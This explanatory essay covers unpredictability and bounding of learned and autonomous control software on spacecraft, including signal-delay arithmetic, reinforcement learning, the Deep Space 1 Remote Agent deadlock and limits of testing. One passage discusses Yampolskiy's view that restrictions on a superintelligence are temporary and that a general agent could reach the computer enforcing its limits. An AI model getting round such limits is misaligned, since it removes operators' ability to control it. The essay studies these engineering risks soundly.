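# Unpredictable behaviour of autonomous AI in space missions and how it can be bounded

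## How spacecraft are commanded and where learned software enters

Onboard software controls a robotic spacecraft. For most of the history of spaceflight, that software did little more than carry out instructions that people had written, checked and transmitted from Earth. Engineers have gradually let it make more decisions, and neural networks now make some of these. Neural networks are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples or in simulation, and they contain no list of rules for an engineer to read.

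*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), by a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that "achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no direct human intervention. Keeping that authority bounded is fairly easy when the software follows a short list of rules, but much harder when it is a trained network. Much of the reason lies in how spacecraft work without such a network.

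### The command chain

Commands for a deep-space mission usually start as requests from the engineers in charge of each subsystem and the scientists in charge of each instrument, who give a time for each command. A sequencing team merges the requests into one time-ordered list that covers a week, a month or longer. *Chapter 15* of NASA's online course in the basics of spaceflight describes a long process of debate, checking, testing and simulation before the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large dish antennas, transmits the list. The spacecraft's central computer stores the sequence and issues each command when the onboard clock reaches a set count.

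One load of commands may last for months during the cruise between planets, while the load for a close flyby can be very long and still run out within hours. For a few critical events, the flight team also rehearses the commands on the spacecraft itself. Before Cassini entered orbit around Saturn, the team ran a slightly altered copy of the real sequence on board, without steps such as rocket firings.

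Teams also send commands for immediate execution, which NASA treats as the riskier kind. An operator can pick the wrong file from a set with similar names, and a file built in haste may contain an error. Some projects forbid operators from typing commands directly into the uplink, because an unnoticed typing error could cause trouble for the mission. Much of a conventional mission's safety therefore comes from people reading and simulating the commands beforehand, which they cannot do when a controller computes its own commands from moment to moment.

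### Turning the vehicle

A stored sequence may order the spacecraft to point its camera at a moon, but it does not specify each movement needed. The attitude control subsystem makes those movements by sensing the spacecraft's orientation (its attitude) and correcting it. Many spacecraft turn using reaction wheels, which are heavy and electrically driven. NASA's *Chapter 11* explains that speeding up a wheel in one direction rotates the spacecraft in the other. Small outside forces, such as the pressure of sunlight, make the wheels build up momentum over time, which thrusters or magnetic devices must then remove.

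The rule that converts a pointing error into a wheel command is usually a fixed formula. A common one, the proportional-derivative law, looks like this for rotation about one axis:

torque = −k_p × (pointing error) − k_d × (rate of turn)

The first term drives the vehicle towards its target and the second acts as a brake. A proportional-integral-derivative law adds a third term that grows with the accumulated error and cancels a steady outside push. Engineers choose the constants, and because the formula is simple, they can calculate whether the motion will settle, how quickly, and under what disturbances.

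Designers treat flexing solar panels and sloshing fuel as disturbances that the controller must withstand, and they tune it cautiously. A large spacecraft can take tens of minutes or even hours to make one big turn, according to *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, a 2025 US Naval Research Laboratory paper by Chapin, Stewart and colleagues. Engineers have mostly accepted this slowness in exchange for software they can analyse.

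The analysis feeds into verification, which shows that a system meets its requirements, and validation, which shows that the requirements fit the mission. For a pointing controller, verification might show that the antenna always settles within a tenth of a degree of its target. Validation would show that this accuracy is enough for the radio link to hold.

The programme for *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, an October 2026 short course from the Keck Institute for Space Studies at Caltech, includes an outline of current mission practice by Issa Nesnas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Nesnas says that scientists and engineers first agree on a feasible mission with minimal risks, then design robust hardware and test it. Nesnas also lists "difficulties in assuring more intelligent systems". Chapin and colleagues are enthusiastic about learned control but concede that it cannot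 easily be formally verified to the level traditional methods allow, and they leave safety guarantees to future research.

### Signal delay and gaps in contact

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance sets a minimum delay for any human response. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the times below for the Moon, Mars and Neptune, and Space Academy, an Australian site, gives the range for Jupiter. The low-orbit figure follows from the Aeolus satellite's altitude of 320 kilometres, given in the European Space Agency's *Adventures in time (and space)* (2020). Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, as EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026) reported.

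| Where the spacecraft is | One-way signal time | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, 320 km overhead | about 1 millisecond | about 2 milliseconds |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 53 minutes | 66 to 106 minutes |
| Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Voyager 1 (November 2026) | 24 hours | 48 hours |

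Correcting a spacecraft's mistake takes at least a full round trip, because news of the mistake has to reach Earth before anyone can send a correction back. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, news of each event took more than 13 minutes to arrive, as ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explained on the eve of the landing. Simon Wood, an engineer who helps fly the Mars Express orbiter, told ESA that the work is like writing letters, since each reply is out of date by the time it arrives.

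Near Earth, signal delay hardly matters, but spacecraft are often out of contact. The operators of Sentinel-1, an Earth-observation satellite in low orbit, communicate with it only once or twice a day because they have a limited number of ground stations. An error just after one contact could therefore go uncorrected for half a day or more. Operators can pay to close this gap with relay satellites. NASA's *Space Communications* describes relays, placed in three regions above the Earth, that give missions such as the International Space Station almost continuous contact.

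Farther out, gaps in contact come from geometry and scheduling. On 6 April 2026 the crewed Artemis II mission passed behind the Moon and lost contact for about 40 minutes, which NASA had planned for. Every two years Mars and Earth are on opposite sides of the Sun, and hot gas from the Sun could corrupt a command and make a spacecraft do something unexpected. NASA therefore stops commanding its Mars missions for about two weeks (in 2023, from 11 to 25 November). During the next such period, NASA had to pause its attempts to reach its MAVEN orbiter, with which it had lost contact, until January 2026 (NASA, 2026). Even at other times, few missions have an antenna on Earth tracking them continuously.

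Some manoeuvres are also too quick for a human operator, even with a good link. This is often true of proximity operations, in which a spacecraft works close to another object to inspect, dock with or repair it. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists the constraints on such manoeuvres, including keep-out zones, safe approach conditions and docking alignment. A vehicle closing at ten centimetres a second from one metre away makes contact in ten seconds. If it were near the Moon, an operator steering it from Earth would spend more than a quarter of that time waiting for signals.

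Autonomy could also save operator time. Chapin and colleagues report that, for a planned US satellite-repair mission with two robotic arms, a highly qualified operator needs hours to days to generate and verify a single arm operation.

### Four kinds of autonomy

Spacecraft have always had some autonomy, and much of it involves no machine learning. Four kinds of autonomy are worth separating because they go wrong in different ways.

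The oldest is the scripted rule, which selects a response that engineers wrote in advance for a condition they foresaw. Onboard fault protection is a set of programs that use such rules to watch for signs of trouble and respond without waiting for the ground. A standard example in NASA's *Chapter 11* is the command-loss timer. Every command from Earth resets the timer to a value such as one week. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the radio receiver or a related part as failed and switches to backup hardware.

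A more drastic response is safe mode, in which the spacecraft secures its power, temperature and communications and waits for instructions from the ground. Designers usually keep a minimal version of the safe-mode instructions in permanent memory, where a runaway program cannot overwrite them. On the Magellan spacecraft, which went to Venus, this version took up one kilobyte. Safe mode interrupts the mission and makes work for the flight team, but NASA rates it as strong and reliable protection.

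A search-based planner decides which activities to do and when. Engineers give it goals and constraints, and it searches for a schedule that satisfies them. NASA's Deep Space 1, a technology demonstrator from the late 1990s, used one to schedule observations and plan the turns they required, while ordinary control laws carried out the turns. The Perseverance rover on Mars also has an onboard planner. The resulting schedule may surprise the engineers who wrote the constraints, but they can still check it against those constraints line by line.

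In learned perception, a trained network interprets sensor data, for example by labelling part of an image as cloud or estimating the angle to a docking target. Satellites have usually sent large batches of pictures to the ground for people and algorithms to sort, but *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports on one that identified what was in view while in orbit. Perception software does not move anything by itself, so AIAA distinguishes perception from reasoning and acting, and notes that not every AI system is autonomous. The distinction becomes less clear when a planner or controller uses the network's output, because a wrong label can then cause a wrong manoeuvre.

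The fourth kind chooses the action itself. A learned controller maps sensor readings to commands using a rule learned in training, usually a neural network. One such controller steered a cube-shaped Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station in May 2025, and another has since turned the small satellite InnoCube. Language-model agents also belong to this kind. In these agents, a model trained on large amounts of text receives a description of the situation and writes the next step or a whole plan, which other software carries out.

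Labels for autonomous spacecraft software can be imprecise. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports the test of an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low Earth orbit, but that term could describe either a trained network or more conventional software choosing the commands.

The effect of a network's error also depends on how much the network controls. Lu and colleagues describe several arrangements. In the most direct, the network's output is the command, so an error goes straight to the wheels or thrusters. In another, a conventional controller computes a command and the network adds a correction to it. In a third, the network only picks a goal every so often, and a conventional controller steers the vehicle there smoothly and accurately, even if the goal is wrong.

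### Reinforcement learning

Most learned controllers in this field come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the program receives an observation, whatever information the designers feed it, and produces an action. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward that scores the result. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Over a very large number of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

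The Astrobee policy, for example, took as input the robot's errors in position and orientation and its linear and angular velocity, according to Chapin and colleagues. It output a force and a torque, which the robot's existing software converted into fan settings. Training rewarded the policy for reducing these errors and penalized it for moving fast. The team trained it on many simulated robots in parallel. They varied the goal, and in some experiments the robot's mass, so that the policy would cope with conditions slightly different from any one simulation.

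Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over starting conditions and chance events. This method is attractive for spacecraft because all the heavy computation happens on the ground. Once trained, a policy can produce a command with little computing power, whereas a conventional optimiser would have to solve a new problem each time.

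Many later problems arise because J is an average. If one run in 10,000 ends in a collision, and each collision subtracts 100 points, collisions lower the average by only a hundredth of a point. A policy that accepts those collisions but gains slightly more than that from quicker manoeuvres will score better overall. Designers can raise the penalty, but Lu and colleagues point out that such a penalty lets the policy trade safety against performance and does not guarantee that any particular flight will respect the constraint. An engineer also cannot inspect the trained network to see whether it contains a rule against collisions, as one could inspect k_p and k_d in the control law above.

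For now, most of the evidence about such policies comes from simulators. Lu and colleagues collected 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to space missions, in a search that ran to October 2026, and found that the tests were mostly simulations. They also found that the reported advantages over conventional methods depended on which methods the researchers chose for comparison and on the test conditions.

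## What "unpredictable" and "uncontrollable" mean for a spacecraft

People call spacecraft software unpredictable for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) write in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that AI components may be non-deterministic or unpredictable at worst, and complex and opaque at best. Holland Michel (2020) also treats "predictable" and "understandable" as separate properties in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI. Whether anyone can control the software is a separate question, and for a spacecraft the answer depends largely on time.

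### Five sources of unpredictability

Some software gives different outputs for the same input because it draws random numbers. During training, a reinforcement learning policy often gives each action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so that the training algorithm can find which actions work. Language models usually choose each word in a similar way. Engineers can largely remove this randomness before flight by making the software always take the most probable option.

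Software with no randomness can still be very sensitive to its input. Suppose a controller must steer left or right around an obstacle dead ahead. Some almost identical starting positions will lead to opposite turns, and a sensor error of a millimetre can decide which way it goes. Small differences can also grow. If each control step widens the gap between two paths by 10 per cent, the gap after 100 steps is nearly 14,000 times its original size.

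Opacity means that engineers cannot tell by inspecting a program why it behaves as it does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace it to training, which sets millions or even billions of numerical weights without providing an explanation for any of them. Opacity is different from unpredictability. Operators can learn from long experience what an opaque system will do, and understanding a fair die does not let anyone predict the next roll. Opacity matters because an engineer who knows why a controller worked in 1,000 tests can argue that it will work in the next situation too, whereas an engineer who doesn't know why has only the test results as evidence.

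A fourth source of unpredictable behaviour is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it operates in. One common form is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real spacecraft behave. Engineers therefore state an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they have shown that a system is fit to act.

Conventional software also has trouble with unfamiliar conditions. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station that engineers had verified by formal, logic-based methods. When the sensors in its rotating joints developed a fault on the station, the software could not distinguish the faulty readings from those caused by a high twisting force. The control system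 froze as a precaution and waited for instructions from Houston.

Finally, the software in flight may differ from the software that engineers tested. A controller may keep learning, radiation may alter the computer's memory, or operators may upload a correction. NASA requires safety-critical software to detect accidental changes to memory and recover to a known safe state.

Engineers can freeze a network by fixing its weights before launch, which prevents further learning. If a frozen network also makes no random draws, it is deterministic, meaning the same input on the same computer always gives the same output. It can still surprise its builders, because surprise depends on what they expected.

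*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. If an engineer gives an action one chance in 1,000 and then sees it happen, the surprise is about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). For a colleague who was certain of the action, it is zero, although both watched the same deterministic network. Engineers can run a copy of the network on the ground to get the exact output for any input they choose, but they don't know which inputs it will receive in flight, and they can't try them all.

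### The time test

A surprising action need not do lasting harm if someone can correct it soon enough. In NASA's draft fault management handbook (2012), the deadline is the time to criticality, which is how long a failure takes to spread from its origin to a critical failure effect. Such an effect irrevocably compromises at least one of the system's objectives. The response latency, which is the time from the fault to its correction, has to be shorter than the time to criticality.

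For a correction from Earth, the latency is a sum:

latency = time until the error shows in the data + wait for contact + signal to Earth + detection and decision + wait for contact + signal to the spacecraft + time to carry out the correction

By this test, a behaviour is uncontrollable from Earth when the sum exceeds the time to criticality. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes the same comparison as a race between the effects of a failure and the response to it. The paper counts detection and diagnosis as part of the response time, so a fast correction doesn't help if the fault takes too long to find. NASA requires safety-critical software to pass a version of this test by responding to an abnormal condition in time to prevent a hazardous event.

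The table below applies the sum to a fast case and a slow one. The fast case is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in February 2021. According to NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*, the descent took about seven minutes and a signal took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. The table assumes that all other steps take no time, which greatly understates how long the operators would need to respond.

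In the slow case, which is hypothetical, a learned scheduler on a Mars orbiter leaves a heater on, and the spacecraft now uses 10 watts more than its solar panels supply. The battery can lose 600 watt-hours before essential systems fail, so the time to criticality is 60 hours.

| Step | Mars landing | Slow power drain |
|---|---|---|
| Error shows in the data | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Wait for contact | 0 | 12 hours |
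| Signal to Earth | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Detection and decision | 0 | 8 hours |
| Wait for contact | 0 | 12 hours |
| Signal to the spacecraft | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Correction on board | 0 | 5 minutes |
| **Response latency** | **22 minutes** | **about 33 hours** |
| **Time to criticality** | **at most 7 minutes** | **60 hours** |

When the signal that Perseverance had entered the Martian atmosphere reached Earth, the rover had already been on the ground for about four minutes. A correction sent immediately would have arrived 15 minutes after touchdown. Even with Mars at its closest, the signal's round trip would take about six of the landing's seven minutes. That would leave one minute for everything else if the error occurred at the top of the atmosphere, and less if it occurred later.

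In the power drain, the operators finish with 27 hours to spare. Their response takes 33 hours, of which signal travel accounts for only 44 minutes. Most of the rest is spent waiting for an antenna, so the mission could respond much faster by paying for more contact time. However, even slow harm can happen too quickly for operators to prevent it. If the heater drew 20 watts more than the panels supplied, the battery would run out after 30 hours, before the operators could correct the problem.

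The result also depends on who makes the correction. A simple onboard program could switch off the heater within seconds. NASA describes a division of work in which onboard software quickly contains the failure and operators later restore the lost function, with a separate deadline for each. A landing is harder because the vehicle cannot stop halfway down and wait for advice. NASA notes that a spacecraft must usually keep working through a fault during critical events such as orbit insertions, flybys and dockings.

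### From unpredictable actions to uncontrollable outcomes

A pessimist could combine these ideas into an argument:

1. Nobody can foresee everything that a learned controller will do.
2. In some parts of a mission, any correction comes too late.
3. Some of the possible harm is irreversible.
4. Therefore, in those parts of the mission, the outcome is beyond human control.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He uses a proof by contradiction to argue that a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable in this sense. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

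This proof does not cover a network that points an antenna, because such a network is not smarter than a person in any general sense. It also does not account for the fact that someone with none of a frozen network's skill can predict its output for a given input by running a copy of it.

Yampolskiy replies in part by citing narrower systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know what move it would make at each turn. A program can be unpredictable in this way without being cleverer than people, since it may search through options that people find hard to handle. Such systems are a better comparison for spacecraft, but they support a weaker conclusion, because Deep Blue's developers could still study its behaviour in any position they chose.

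Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science which implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever produce a particular output. But engineers need an answer about only one program, and for some programs they can get it. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that deterministic systems are much easier to control. He is pessimistic there about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. A frozen network is also a fixed program, though a vastly larger one. The premise holds only as a practical limit, in that engineers cannot list in advance what a large network will do in every situation it might meet.

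Operators on Earth would be too late to correct a fault during a Mars landing, but not in the case of the 10-watt power drain. Onboard software can often act in time because it can respond within a fraction of a second. However, Johnson and colleagues point out that each new detector can raise a false alarm and trigger a response to a failure that does not exist.

Whether harm is irreversible depends on the mission's objectives. NASA contrasts a comet flyby, which collects all its scientific data in one short encounter, with a survey that must cover 95 per cent of the Earth's surface five times. An hour of bad pointing could ruin the flyby without damaging the spacecraft, while the survey could make up the loss on later orbits. Designers can also influence whether harm is irreversible, and NASA tells them to ask whether the spacecraft can cancel and retry an event such as a docking.

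Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because actions can be unforeseen and impossible to correct from Earth without leading to a bad outcome. It would also have to be true that nothing on the spacecraft keeps unforeseen actions within harmless bounds. Operators on Earth could not have corrected Perseverance's descent, and a crash would have been irreversible. But NASA did not regard the landing as beyond its control, since its engineers had exercised that control beforehand, in the design.

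### Bounding outcomes without predicting actions

To predict a controller is to say which command it will issue. To bound it is to show that every command it could issue leads somewhere acceptable. If U is the set of commands that can reach the hardware and H is the set of harmful states, the claim is:

for every sequence of commands drawn from U, the spacecraft's state stays outside H

This claim does not mention how the controller chooses its commands, so it can hold for a network that nobody understands.

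Suppose an inspection craft floats at rest five metres from a space station. Its thrusters can accelerate it by at most 0.01 metres per second squared, and a learned controller has command of them for 20 seconds. At worst, the network thrusts straight at the station for the whole time:

distance covered = ½ × 0.01 × 20² = 2 metres

speed reached = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 metres per second

A simple braking program then takes over and fires the thrusters the other way at full power:

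stopping distance = 0.2² ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 2 metres

The craft stops one metre from the station. Nothing else the network could do in those 20 seconds would bring it closer. With 25 seconds in command, however, the two distances could add up to 6.25 metres, and the braking would come too late. Engineers define a safe set as a set of states from which some permitted sequence of commands can keep the craft out of harm indefinitely.

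The calculation assumes nothing about the network, but it does assume that the thruster valves don't stick open, the station stays still, the braking program works, and the starting distance really is five metres. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this general approach, in which simpler "guards" provide assurance while the designers assume little or nothing about the AI. They say its main weakness is that a guard often needs machine learning itself to perceive its surroundings. If a trained network estimates the starting distance from a camera image, an error in that estimate could invalidate the bound.

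Yampolskiy's 2019 paper does not rule out bounding an AI's behaviour. It grants that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions and can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps towards it. It also quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities, much as the thruster calculation does. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but that people can still aim for safer AI.

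In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy is more pessimistic about restrictions and writes that limits on what a superintelligence can do are at best temporary. This is a minor concern for a network whose only output is a thrust command, but a greater one for a general-purpose agent with access to the computer that enforces the limits.

A bound also covers only the harms that engineers thought to include in H. A cap on thrust, for example, does not protect against a controller that stops issuing commands when it should act. Deep Space 1 had a failure of this kind in 1999.

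### The Remote Agent deadlock

In May 1999 NASA handed control of Deep Space 1 to a program called the Remote Agent. It combined an onboard planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a module that diagnosed faults. It reasoned from rules and models that people had written and used no trained network. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) is the team's own account of what happened.

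The Remote Agent took over on the morning of Monday 17 May for a test that the team expected to last two days. Almost at once, the planner surprised the team by searching along a different path from the one they had seen on the ground, although conditions seemed practically identical. The team later found that a file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the one on the testbed. The planner had found a correct plan for a slightly different problem.

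The second, more serious surprise came at about seven the next morning, when the team realised that the Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the cause in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The executive ran several tasks at once, and two of them relied on signals from each other. One task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. If the counter had not changed, the task slept until the next signal woke it.

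In flight, a signal arrived just after the check and just before the task went to sleep, so the task missed it and slept. The other task was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping task could send, so neither could continue. This is called a deadlock. Programmers can prevent it by putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a piece of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The deadlock had never appeared on the ground, despite more than 300 hours of system-level tests and thousands of runs of the same sequence by the two tasks. Havelund and colleagues explain that testers do not control the order in which tasks run, which is highly sensitive to the operating environment, including whatever else the computer is doing. A tiny difference in timing therefore determined whether the tasks deadlocked, and the flight produced a timing that had not occurred on the testbeds. Engineers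 could read every line of the code, so the failure was not due to opacity.

Havelund and colleagues had already found an error of the same form in another part of the executive in 1997. They used a model checker, a tool that tries every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. After that study ended, the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight, and nobody checked it in the same way.

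So software can surprise its makers without any learning. A neural network could still be worse, because it may contain no single faulty line, whereas the Remote Agent team had found the faulty code by late Tuesday afternoon and knew how to repair it. The Remote Agent was also an experiment, and NASA did not hold it to the testing standards for flight software.

The deadlock was unpredictable but controllable. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger while the engine ran, so the operators had time to investigate before they ended the test. The designers had also provided what they called a safety net, which allowed a single command from the ground or the onboard fault protection to disable the Remote Agent completely. It worked even though no one had foreseen a deadlock. If the same fault had occurred during a landing, a command from Earth would have come too late, and only the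 onboard protection could have helped.

The team quickly wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project refused to upload it because it had not had enough testing. Nayak and colleagues report that a review board had been similarly cautious before the flight, rejecting 18 of 66 proposed software changes, including six of the last ten. The project judged that the bug was unlikely to recur in a short test. On Friday 21 May the unpatched Remote Agent ran for another six hours without locking up, though a contingency procedure was ready in case it did. A fault in supporting software interrupted the start of the ion engine, but the experiment met all its remaining objectives.

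## Why tests and proofs before launch leave gaps

The Remote Agent team found faults in its software by reading the code. Engineers cannot do this with a learned controller, so they must judge it mainly by its behaviour. They can run it many times in simulation, or try to prove what it will do over a whole range of conditions.

### Requirements and code coverage

In conventional software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for it. A reviewer can then point to the lines that close a valve when pressure gets too high, and to the test that checks them. A trained network may have an overall requirement, such as pointing within half a degree of a target, but no individual weight corresponds to any part of that requirement. Even the engineers who tested Perseverance's planner could check its schedules against written constraints.

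Code coverage also loses most of its meaning. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed, and standards for safety-critical software usually demand a lot of it. But each unit of a neural network, called a neuron, performs the same small calculation:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x values are the neuron's inputs, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and f is a fixed function. The program repeats this calculation for every neuron, so a single test runs almost every line of the code.

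A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two tests may be enough to cover both branches of that code. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Astrobee controller as relatively small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A ReLU network of that size has up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each can give a different formula for the command. Full code coverage therefore shows that the arithmetic runs, but it provides very little evidence about whether the commands are right.

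### Counting clean runs

Engineers can instead treat the controller as a sealed box and count failures. Suppose it fails on a proportion p of runs, with the conditions of each run drawn at random. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence, engineers find the value for which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

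(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 runs, engineers need 29,956 runs without a failure, or about 30,000. This is about three times 10,000 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one run fails, they need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. If they retrain the network to remove the failure, they need a fresh set of runs, because they have now adjusted the network to pass the old ones.

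*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (El Hariry, Cini and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks trained to turn ArgoMoon, a small deep-space satellite. The researchers considered it extremely difficult to prove that a neural controller will settle, so they tested each network in 10,000 simulated runs. With all three reaction wheels working, even the worst run came within 0.01 radians (about half a degree) of the target in less than 100 seconds. By the formula above, the failure probability is below about 1 in 3,300.

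That number applies only to the conditions the team sampled. Every test run began with a turn of 144 to 180 degrees, and the satellite and its wheels started at rest, so the runs provide no statistical evidence about a satellite that is already tumbling. The team also ran tens of experiments on representative flight hardware, but even 30 runs without a failure would only show that the failure probability is below about 10 per cent.

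Random runs can also miss a small region of starting states where the controller fails. If it fails in 1 of every 100,000 starting states, 30,000 random runs have a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures. The bound remains correct, because failures are rare under random sampling. In flight, however, a biased sensor could hold the spacecraft inside that region, where the controller would fail every time.

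Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, consider random simulation unsuitable for verifying safety because of adversarial examples, inputs that differ almost imperceptibly from ordinary ones but make a network fail badly. A conventional control law can also fail between test points, but engineers can usually work out from its formula how much a small change in the input can affect the output.

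### Ultra-reliable software

Some systems need failure probabilities so low that nobody could demonstrate them by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about conventional programs. Life-critical systems have historically had to keep the probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. If software receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is:

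P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Software that receives ten inputs a second processes 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour mission. To keep the chance of a failure during the mission at one in a billion, it may fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

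Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In their example, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the program and combine the outputs by vote. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which testers cannot confirm at such low failure rates. Neural networks have the same difficulty, since two networks trained in the same simulator can both learn its mistakes.

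Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Most robotic missions do not need one-in-a-billion reliability, but even a modest target can take a lot of testing to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, showing that a controller has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a mission without failing takes about 300 failure-free missions. If each lasts five years, that is 1,500 years of operation.

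Faster simulation can provide more test hours. Stewart and colleagues trained their policy on 10,000 simulated robots at once. If each simulation also ran 1,000 times faster than real time, engineers could cover 10 billion hours in about six weeks. However, those hours would only show how the controller behaves in the simulator. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that the simulator omits something that would make the controller fail, no number of simulated runs can support a claim that the controller's chance of failure is one in a billion.

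### The sim-to-real gap

A simulator can use a slightly wrong mass for a spacecraft, or leave out friction in a wheel or a delay between a command and its effect. Such errors affect conventional controllers too, but a trained network can learn to depend on unnoticed peculiarities of the simulator. More runs in the same simulator do not reveal this dependence, because they all contain the same error.

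The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws quantities such as mass and delay at random from chosen ranges, either at the start of each training run or at each step. The training algorithm then favours policies that do well on average across these variations. Engineers hope that the real spacecraft will fall within the ranges, but they can only vary what they have thought of, and a good average can hide a rare combination of values on which the policy fails.

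El Hariry and colleagues added random delays of half a second to one second to the control loop during training. They credit these delays for the networks' good performance on ArgoMoon's computer and attitude control hardware. The test covered real processing and timing, but a second, very accurate simulator supplied the satellite's motion. The test would not have revealed an error about the satellite's physics that both simulators shared.

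The Astrobee experiment went further by flying a real robot. Training had 22 levels of difficulty, with increasing variation in the goal and, at later levels, in the robot's mass. In simulation, the policy that later flew came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal in about 92 per cent of runs, compared with about 10 per cent for a policy trained without the levels. The gap was just as wide when the simulated robot had its normal mass, so the gradual increase in difficulty and the wider range of goals probably mattered more than the varied mass.

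Stewart and colleagues trained a third policy with much larger mass changes from the start. This seems to have helped a little. In the most extreme mass test, the third policy succeeded in 92 per cent of runs, compared with 89 per cent for the policy that flew. But when they simulated undocking with different masses, Astrobee's conventional controller kept to its normal path at least as well as any of the learned policies.

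On the space station, Astrobee's learned policy stopped short of the half-metre target when undocking, though within the permitted error. The InnoCube satellite also behaved somewhat differently in orbit than in its simulator. Astrobee's result shows that a policy can still work when moved from simulation to space, but a few successful manoeuvres inside the station cannot establish a low failure rate. The flown policy had missed its goal in about 8 per cent of simulated runs, which would be far too often for a vehicle approaching a crewed station.

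### Radiation and stored weights

Space radiation can change the network itself. A high-energy particle that passes through a memory chip can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A network the size of Astrobee's has more than 5,000 weights and constants, which take up about 170,000 bits if the computer stores each as a standard 32-bit number.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Flipping the least significant bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, which is harmless. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The affected neuron may then stay stuck at one extreme whatever its input. In ordinary code, a flipped bit often produces an invalid instruction that stops the program, but a corrupted weight is usually still a valid number. The network therefore keeps issuing commands, which may be wrong in only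 some situations.

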